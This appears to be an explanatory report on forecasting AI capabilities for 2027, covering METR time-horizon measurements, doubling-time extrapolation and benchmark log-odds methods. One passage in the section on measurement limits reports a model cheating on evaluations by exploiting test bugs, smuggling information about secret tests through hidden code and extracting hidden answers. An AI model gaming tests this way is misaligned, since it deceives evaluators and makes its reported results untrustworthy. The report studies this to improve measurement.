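# Forecasting AI capabilities for 2027 from the progress of the past twelve months

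## What is being forecast, and where AI stood in December 2025 and December 2026

An AI capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Forecasts one or two years ahead usually start by measuring how much the systems improved over a recent period and extrapolating from that. In this report, the recent period is the twelve months from December 2025 to December 2026, and the forecast dates are mid-2027 and the end of 2027. Governments writing AI rules and companies deciding what to automate plan roughly that far ahead.

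Projecting the past twelve months of AI progress into 2027 is simple arithmetic, but it requires a number, so the forecaster first has to decide how to measure progress.

### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast specifies a measure, a date, a set of systems and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% probability that, by 31 December 2027, at least one AI system on general sale will complete, in half of its attempts, software tasks that take a skilled programmer 40 hours. In January 2028, anyone with access to the test could check whether this had happened. Checking the 60% figure itself would take many forecasts, since about sixty of every hundred events given that probability should happen.

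ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference in Las Vegas on 1 December 2026 that what people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. His remark gives a date but none of the other details a forecast needs, and it is hard to think of an observation in December 2027 that would show him wrong.

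A forecast needs to specify its measure because a model can improve on one measure and disappoint on another. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported new highs on tests of professional and scientific work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, described a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and said most of the feedback he had seen was negative. A forecast that the next model will be "better" could therefore be right on one measure and wrong on another. The forecast should also specify a budget. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its September predecessor on one of the tests of professional and scientific work, at less than a third of the cost, and a forecaster who has not fixed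 a budget cannot say how much of that counts as progress.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, released or not. An *internal model* is one that its developer uses but has not released. A *deployed system* is a model, with its tools and safeguards, that customers or the public can use. Deployed systems can differ widely even when they share a model. On 9 June 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, both running on the same underlying model. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), an older and weaker model answered most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology in place of Fable 5. What AI could do in cybersecurity that day therefore depended on which system was used.

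### Tests, training and the units of progress

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. This has happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that ranges from history to computer science. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and errors in about 6.5% of the questions leave almost no room for higher scores (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

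A test result also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI updated its harness, Codex, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model and updated harness together completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous model did in the existing product. The figure doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

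Developers first teach a model to predict very large amounts of text, which is called *pre-training*. They then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. RL is easiest to apply where a computer can score the attempts, as with code and mathematics, which is one reason progress in those fields may not carry over to others.

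Two measures are meant to stay useful for longer than any single benchmark. The *time horizon*, which the Californian research group METR introduced, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, and it may also fail it half the time. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

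### Three simple rules

Suppose a measure stood at 10 in December 2025 and 40 in December 2026. A forecaster could simply assume that it will stay at 40, rise by the same amount each year (30), or grow by the same factor each year (4).

Growth by a constant factor is exponential, and its formula is

level = starting level × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

where the *doubling time* is the time in which the quantity doubles. Going from 10 to 40 takes two doublings, and two doublings in twelve months make a doubling time of six months. (In general, divide the elapsed time by the base-2 logarithm of the end value over the start value.) Twelve months on, the formula gives 40 × 2^(12/6) = 160. After twenty-four months it gives 40 × 2^(24/6) = 640.

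| Rule | December 2026 | June 2027 (6 months) | December 2027 (12 months) | December 2028 (24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Same absolute gain | 40 | 55 | 70 | 100 |
| Same growth factor | 40 | 80 | 160 | 640 |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 2 for mid-2027, 4 for December 2027, and 16 for December 2028. By December 2028, the forecast depends mostly on which rule is used to make it.

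The two readings aren't enough to choose between a straight line and an exponential curve, because both pass exactly through 10 and 40. A third reading would help. A value near 2.5 in December 2024 would support the exponential curve, whereas the straight line would put that month at −20, which most measures cannot reach. Without a third reading, the forecaster needs another reason to expect one kind of growth over the other. Sometimes the scale provides one. On a benchmark that runs from 0% to 100%, exponential growth cannot continue for another year, because a second fourfold increase would take 40% to 160%.

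Exponential extrapolation is also sensitive to its last data point. If the true value in December 2026 was 30 rather than the measured 40, the yearly growth factor falls from 4 to 3, and the two-year forecast falls from 640 to 270. Lowering the last reading by a quarter cuts the forecast by more than half because that reading is both the starting point and part of the growth estimate.

### The releases from December 2025 to December 2026

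The twelve-month period begins just after three model launches. Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, after an urgent internal effort to respond to Google, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*.

OpenAI then released three model families within six months: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 (listed in its economists' *The demand for frontier intelligence*). Its president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 a "generational leap", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Several of Anthropic's releases mainly made existing abilities cheaper. Claude Opus 5 came close to the abilities of Fable 5 at half the price, by the company's account in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). Two months later, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*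 (2026), Anthropic announced a model that matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Releases like these let more people use existing abilities, but they may add only a little to what the best models can do.

In October, Meta launched a family of models that it said could compete at the frontier. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) treats that claim as a test of the company's AI investments. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) tabulates from the companies' own announcements.

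| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Windows Report |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Storyboard18 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Lee |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5; Claude Mythos 5, restricted (Anthropic) | MacRumors |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | OpenAI |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Anthropic |
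| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Axios |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Anthropic |
| 12 October 2026 | New model family (Meta) | Fried |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | TecAdmin |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2; Claude Mythos 5.2, restricted (Anthropic) | TecAdmin |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | TecAdmin |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | TecAdmin |

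Infobae (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra a day later, to 18 November. The early December launches were narrower. On 2 December, OpenAI offered eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber, a model for security work, according to ETV Bharat's *ओपनएआयनं सादर केलं नवीन जीपीटी 6.2 मॉडेल* (2026). *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026) covered the Chinese company's release of Step 5 on 3 December. StepFun reports that the model more than doubled its preview version's score on one coding test.

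At the start of the window, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate who had taken the company's two-hour engineering exam, as Windows Report's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 with major upgrades in coding and reasoning* reported. At the end of it, Anthropic reported that more than a thousand software agents running on Claude Fable 5.2 had written an operating system in eight days, with drivers, file storage, a user interface and an installer. (An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act by itself over many steps.) In a second experiment, agents took about 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports both results and notes that they come from the developer.

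The two-hour exam and the eight-day operating system project do not give a reliable growth rate. The exam tested a single model, while the operating system took a thousand agents and presumably cost a great deal, and Anthropic chose which experiment to publicise. Everyday reliability in late 2026 looks more modest. According to Infobae, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 35% of the internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The size of that rise is uncertain, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

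### Observing 2026, predicting 2027

The state of AI in December 2026, which a year ago could only be forecast, can now be observed, though imprecisely. The models exist, outsiders can test them, and users can report problems with them. Anyone who made a properly specified prediction in December 2025 can now check whether it was right.

No one can do that for 2027, but June should be easier to forecast than the end of the year. Developers test models internally before they sell them, so part of what customers will use in June 2027 may already be running inside a laboratory. The models they will use at the end of 2027 are less likely to exist yet. Anthropic, for example, has postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), so anyone forecasting what that model will do must do so before it has been trained.

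The record behind such a forecast is short. Twelve months of progress may consist of one large jump or of several small ones, and the total looks the same either way. Take the invented series again, and suppose that jumps arrive at random. Perhaps they come about once a year and each multiplies the level by 4. Perhaps they come about four times a year and each multiplies it by 1.4. Both accounts fit a rise from 10 to 40, and both put the middle forecast for December 2027 at 160. They disagree about the risk around it. With rare large jumps, there is a 37% chance that the next year brings none at all, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 40 to 640. With frequent small ones, the chance of an empty year drops below 2% and the range narrows to about 80 to 450. (The calculation assumes a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a constant average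 rate.)

Counting the models in the release table will not decide between the two. Some of those models made existing abilities cheaper, and successive models from one developer probably share much of their design, so they are not independent observations. Measurement error can also look like a jump. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the uncertainty around the newer figure was so wide that Lee could not say whether progress had sped up or the result was a statistical artefact.

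A December-to-December window has the advantage of starting and ending at similar points in the release cycle, shortly after a burst of flagship releases. A window that closed on 8 November 2026 would have missed Fable 5.2, the general release of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and would have given a lower rate of progress only because of its timing. Release timing affects longer series less, and METR's measurements of task length go back to GPT-2, a model from 2019.

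## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum, so it can in principle keep doubling for as long as models keep improving. It is also measured in hours, which people outside the field can understand. But much of the uncertainty in a forecast that extrapolates METR's series comes from how the group converts a model's attempts at a set of tasks into a single number of hours.

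### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its estimates. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long.) Each task must stand alone, be scorable by a computer, and be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

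*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring AI capability by how long tasks take humans. Human time isn't an obvious measure of how hard a task is for a machine, but METR gave two reasons to think it works when it announced the paper. Models seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

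METR then chooses a harness by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. The model gets six attempts at each task in a larger test set, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Software and human reviewers check the resulting runs, about a thousand in total, for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the test.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the logarithm of human time increases. It can be written as

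p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs, H is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure looks for the H and k that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals H, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 instead and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = H / 4^(1/k)

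In late February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The first is about 14 times the second, which makes k about 0.53. With those values, the curve predicts a success rate of 37% on 40-hour tasks and 23% on 145-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a model can sometimes complete tasks far beyond its 50% horizon and still fail one in five tasks that take a person about an hour.

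The curve also averages over tasks that differ a lot in how well they suit a model. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it also looked at the model's results on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a user can get any task of that length done by trying twice.

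### From a set of models to a trend

METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line:

log₂ H = a + b × (release date)

If dates are in months, the slope b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1/b months. A slope of 0.25 means a doubling time of four months.

The line is fitted to every model in the series, so the newest model may sit above or below it. A forecaster can extrapolate from the line or from the newest model. If that model's horizon is twice what the line predicts for its release date, starting from the model doubles the predicted horizon at every later date.

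METR chose an exponential trend after finding that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, it fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach an infinite horizon at a finite date. The group also decided against an S-curve, which would level off, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but growth could still level off.

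### The measurements since late 2025

In January 2026, METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. The new suite, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The switch changed the estimates for the same models, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

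In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are scarce. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. Small changes in the curve affect estimates for the strongest models most, because these models fail so few tasks that the data barely determine where the curve crosses 50% success.

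By May, METR's task suite was too easy for the newest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The group published a larger revision, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks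 that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
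| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 h, depending on scoring | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

(The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are from January, before the March correction. The one for GPT-5.2 follows from Lee's remark that the Opus 4.6 estimate was twice as long.)

If a working week is 40 hours, the best measured horizon went from about 6 hours in December 2025 to about 40 in September 2026. That is 2.7 doublings in a little under nine months, or one every 3.2 months, which is close to the reported 3.6 months. However, this calculation compares readings from two task suites, and the January revision showed that a new suite can shift a model's estimate by half even when the model is unchanged.

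Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar estimate. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into horizons and got 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. His estimate isn't fully independent, because the conversion relies on METR's earlier measurements.

### Choosing a doubling time

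The doubling time depends heavily on how far back the forecaster looks. The table below shows METR's January figures in days, and the last column converts the TH1.1 figure into growth per year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
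| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

Both suites show faster growth in the shorter windows. Press accounts of the November update say that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper reported about seven months for the whole period since 2019. METR rounds 196 days, or about six and a half months, up to seven months.

Changing the task suite from TH1 to TH1.1 also made the trend line steeper, because the estimates for old models went down and those for recent models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the tasks. METR called the new suite an improvement overall, and it probably was, but there is no independent standard for which mix of software tasks is right.

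The estimate for the shortest window also uses the fewest models. METR gives no uncertainty interval for growth since 2024, and calculations by others show how much such estimates can vary. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), written in August 2025, estimates a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. By these figures, progress in 2024 was only a little faster than the historical pace, but METR's window starting in 2024 also includes the rapid gains of late 2025.

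One reason to trust the shorter windows anyway is that developers changed how they train models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. That means doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between METR's estimates of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could expand RL very quickly while it took up a small share of their computing budgets, but that once it takes up a large share, it cannot grow much faster than the budget itself. If press accounts of the November update are right, any slowdown by then was too small to distinguish from noise.

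Any speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. METR's tasks have mostly been similar, so a doubling time of 3.6 months describes progress on technical work whose results can be checked.

The forecast depends on how the horizon is defined as well as on the window. People also fail long tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time may be doing better than the humans who tried. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, uses METR's data on human attempts to find the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as people. The post reports that this horizon has doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and suggests that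 models could match human reliability at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

Comparing models with people rather than with a fixed 50% success rate makes sense, but the resulting horizon is fragile because it is the point where two falling curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either one moves that point a long way. The human curve also depends on how hard paid testers try before giving up on a ten-hour task. A tester who quits after three hours because the fee no longer seems worth it counts as a failure, just like one who could not have solved the task. The 1.9-month figure is better evidence that the definition matters than that progress is that fast.

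The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a separate series on cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) and plots the success rate at each level by model release date, starting in 2023. These results are a useful check on METR's because the institute uses its own tasks, which are unlikely to share all the quirks of METR's suite.

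Success rates by level can be converted into a doubling time if people are timed on the tasks. Suppose apprentice tasks take a person two hours and practitioner tasks take 16. If models reach a 50% success rate on the practitioner tasks 15 months after they reached it on the apprentice tasks, the horizon has doubled three times in 15 months, or once every five months. The levels also help with saturation, because expert tasks can still show differences between models that solve nearly every apprentice task.

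### From September 2026 to the end of 2027

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, 16 months before the end of 2027. Starting from 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives

40 × 2^(16/3.6) = 40 × 21.8 ≈ 870 hours

and a doubling time of seven months gives

40 × 2^(16/7) = 40 × 4.9 ≈ 195 hours.

At 40 hours a week, 870 hours is about five months of work for one person, and 195 hours is about five weeks. The next table adds the other two rates from METR's January figures.

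| Doubling time | End of June 2027 | End of December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 430 h | 1,800 h |
| 3.6 months | 270 h | 870 h |
| 131 days | 200 h | 530 h |
| 7 months | 110 h | 195 h |

The highest forecast for June is four times the lowest, and for December it is nine times the lowest. All four forecasts assume that the starting point of "about a working week" is right, but this is a round figure from a press account, and earlier estimates for leading models were uncertain by more than a factor of two in at least one direction. If the true value in September was between 20 and 80 hours, the forecast for December 2027 is 435 to 1,740 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 100 to 390 hours with a doubling time of seven months.

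It is sometimes easier to choose a task length and forecast when AI will reach it. A working month is about 170 hours, roughly two doublings beyond a working week. If a frontier model's 50% horizon on software tasks was 40 hours in September, it would reach a month in April 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in November with a doubling time of seven months. Forecasting the date makes the disagreement between the two rates look smaller, because both dates fall before the end of 2027, and it may be more useful for planning. If the true horizon in September was 20 hours, both dates slip by one doubling time.

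Some forecasters expect the length of tasks that AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument for this is that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes may carry over from long tasks to longer ones, making the step from one month to two easier than the step from one hour to two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) made no such forecast. In a discussion of the paper on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors explained that any such forecast relies heavily on assumptions, such as whether the pace increases by 10% or 20% with each doubling.

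Forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth depend heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling after September 2026 takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 1,900 hours by the end of December 2027, a little over twice the ordinary exponential forecast. If each takes 20% less, the horizon reaches about 37,000 hours, or 18 years of one person's work, and becomes infinite two months later. Nobody could distinguish 10% from 20% using readings as uncertain as those of 2026, so faster-than-exponential growth is better treated as a tail of the forecast than as its central estimate, unless there is direct evidence that something is shortening the doubling time.

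### Where the measurement breaks down

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026, hard enough tasks had become scarce. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It solved four of them reliably. With so few failures, the data barely constrained the curve at the long end, so the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

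The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason why she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true times, the horizons of the strongest models will also be about twice their true length. Older models' horizons depend on short tasks with measured times, so they won't be affected, and the error will look like an extra doubling of progress.

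The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that any rate based on the last few models is almost meaningless. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the newer model's horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time is about two months. The bottom of its interval implies no growth, and the top implies a doubling every three weeks. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

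A longer trend is more reliable because an error in one of a dozen measurements changes the fitted line only slightly. However, the errors in different models' estimates are not independent. METR uses the same long tasks for every recent model, so a mistake in a task's estimated time or scoring affects all of them in the same direction, and adding more models will not average it out.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and TH2 contains some, but timing people on them gets expensive. To put an upper limit on a horizon of 870 hours, METR would need tasks that a model with that horizon usually fails, and those would take a person well over five months of work. Timing three professionals on one such task would take more than a year of paid work, and the model would be out of date by the time they finished. Estimated human times will probably become more common as horizons grow. Anyone forecasting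 870 hours for December 2027 should say how an outsider would verify it, because a task suite that could measure it may not exist by then.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

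The estimate depends on whether an evaluator scores such a run as a failure, leaves it out or accepts it as a success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates under these three rules were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The largest is about 4.6 doublings above the smallest, or more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change the estimate by as much as the progress forecast from September 2026 to the end of 2027.

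None of the three rules for scoring cheating runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures suits customers, who can't use a program that only fools its tests. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, and it may well cheat more when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures skill at finding shortcuts, a real ability but not the one the time horizon is meant to capture. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts affects how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could follow the same rule and get a different number.

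A forecast should use the same scoring rule throughout, chosen in advance. If cheating counts as failure for one model but is left out for the next, the trend will reflect the change in scoring as well as progress. Even a consistent rule won't fully prevent distortion if models cheat more as they get stronger, because the choice of rule will then affect the results more each year.

### Witkin's and Marcus's objections

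In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against other agents. Few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for mistakes, whereas an engineer at work could delete a customer's database.

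METR accepts most of this criticism. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later studies, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. Models in the November update still fell short of people on tasks that call for judgement. METR defends the trend on the grounds that the horizons it measured in other fields differed in length but showed similar exponential growth.

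If real work is harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor, Witkin's objection lowers the forecast but doesn't change the growth rate. A factor of eight would delay the forecast capabilities by three doublings, which is 11 months at the fast rate and 21 months at the slow one. The objection is more serious if the factor is growing. Naam argues that it is, using laboratories' records of how often agents succeed at the laboratories' own research tasks.

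Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, whom he describes as the researchers' peers. METR replies that they are skilled professionals, mostly graduates of leading universities, who start each task without prior knowledge of it. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in normal work. Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 40-hour horizon might correspond to four hours of an experienced employee's time.

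Errors in the measured length of tasks would affect the doubling time only if they were proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others. This could happen because newcomers may lose proportionally more time on long projects, which have more unfamiliar code to understand. If a tenfold increase in an expert's time corresponded to a sixteenfold increase in a newcomer's, METR's horizon would double four times while the expert's doubled 3.3 times. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be about 4.3 months, and the increase by the end of 2027 would be 13-fold instead of 22-fold.

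In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects ranking them by how long they take people. One of his examples is a program that processes payments across time zones and currencies without duplicating any. It has a 3,000-word specification, and METR's dataset lists it at 23 hours 37 minutes. Two tasks that take a person equally long can be very different for a model. One may consist of routine code, while the other depends on a single subtle rule about time zones.

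METR found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. But GPT-5 always completed some tasks of about two hours and always failed others, so human time is a good guide to average success over many tasks and a poor guide to success on any particular one. A forecast that models will have an 870-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model would have even odds of completing a particular company's five-month project.

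Marcus also objects to the 50% threshold, and few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate from a much lower level. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, whereas its 50% horizon was already at the limit of what METR could measure. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one faulty task could distort the result.

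With the February values for Opus 4.6, the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. The curve is not reliable that far out, and flawed tasks could account for some of the failures. METR nevertheless expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from nine seconds in February 2026, it will reach one minute in December 2026, about ten minutes at the end of 2027, and an hour in the autumn of 2028.

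## Extrapolating benchmark scores and capability indexes

METR's time horizon mostly covers software work. Benchmarks cover a much wider range, from law to board games, and most report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A percentage can't keep doubling, so extrapolating one requires a different method.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark typically has a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones, and a majority in between. If a model series improves steadily, its score rises slowly at first, quickly as the models begin to solve the tasks of medium difficulty, and slowly again once only the hardest remain. Plotted against time, the score forms an S-curve.

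Forecasters straighten this curve by converting the score to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of tasks solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. The steps look unequal as percentages, but each one multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by the same amount, about 2.7. If the S-curve is a logistic curve, the log-odds rise in a straight line over time. A forecaster can extend the line and convert the result back to a percentage.

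Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields, makes a good example because it still has room at the top. The best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.87 to 0.46, or 2.33 in about 20 months. Another 15 months at the same pace add 1.75, which gives log-odds of 2.21 in December 2027 and a score of

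1 / (1 + e^(−2.21)) ≈ 90%.

The same line gives 82% for June 2027. A straight line through the percentages themselves would give 97% in December 2027 and pass 100% a month later.

An error in the last score changes the forecast fairly little. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists scores of 57.2% and 65.0% for the two models when they could use tools. Ending the line at either score moves the December forecast only to 87% or 92%, because the curve flattens near the top. Mixing test conditions is riskier. If the first score came from a model without tools and the last from a model with them, the slope includes the gain from tools as if it were progress, and the forecast adds a second gain of the same size.

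Correcting for faulty questions also lowers the forecast. If the official answer to one question in ten is wrong, a model that always knows the right answer will score about 90%. The forecaster can allow for this ceiling by dividing each score by it before taking the log-odds, then multiplying by it after converting the forecast back to a score. The forecast for December 2027 falls from 90% to 84% with a ceiling of 90%, and to 77% with a ceiling of 80%. Epoch AI makes a similar correction for one benchmark, and also subtracts the score that a model would get by guessing.

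### How quickly a benchmark can run out

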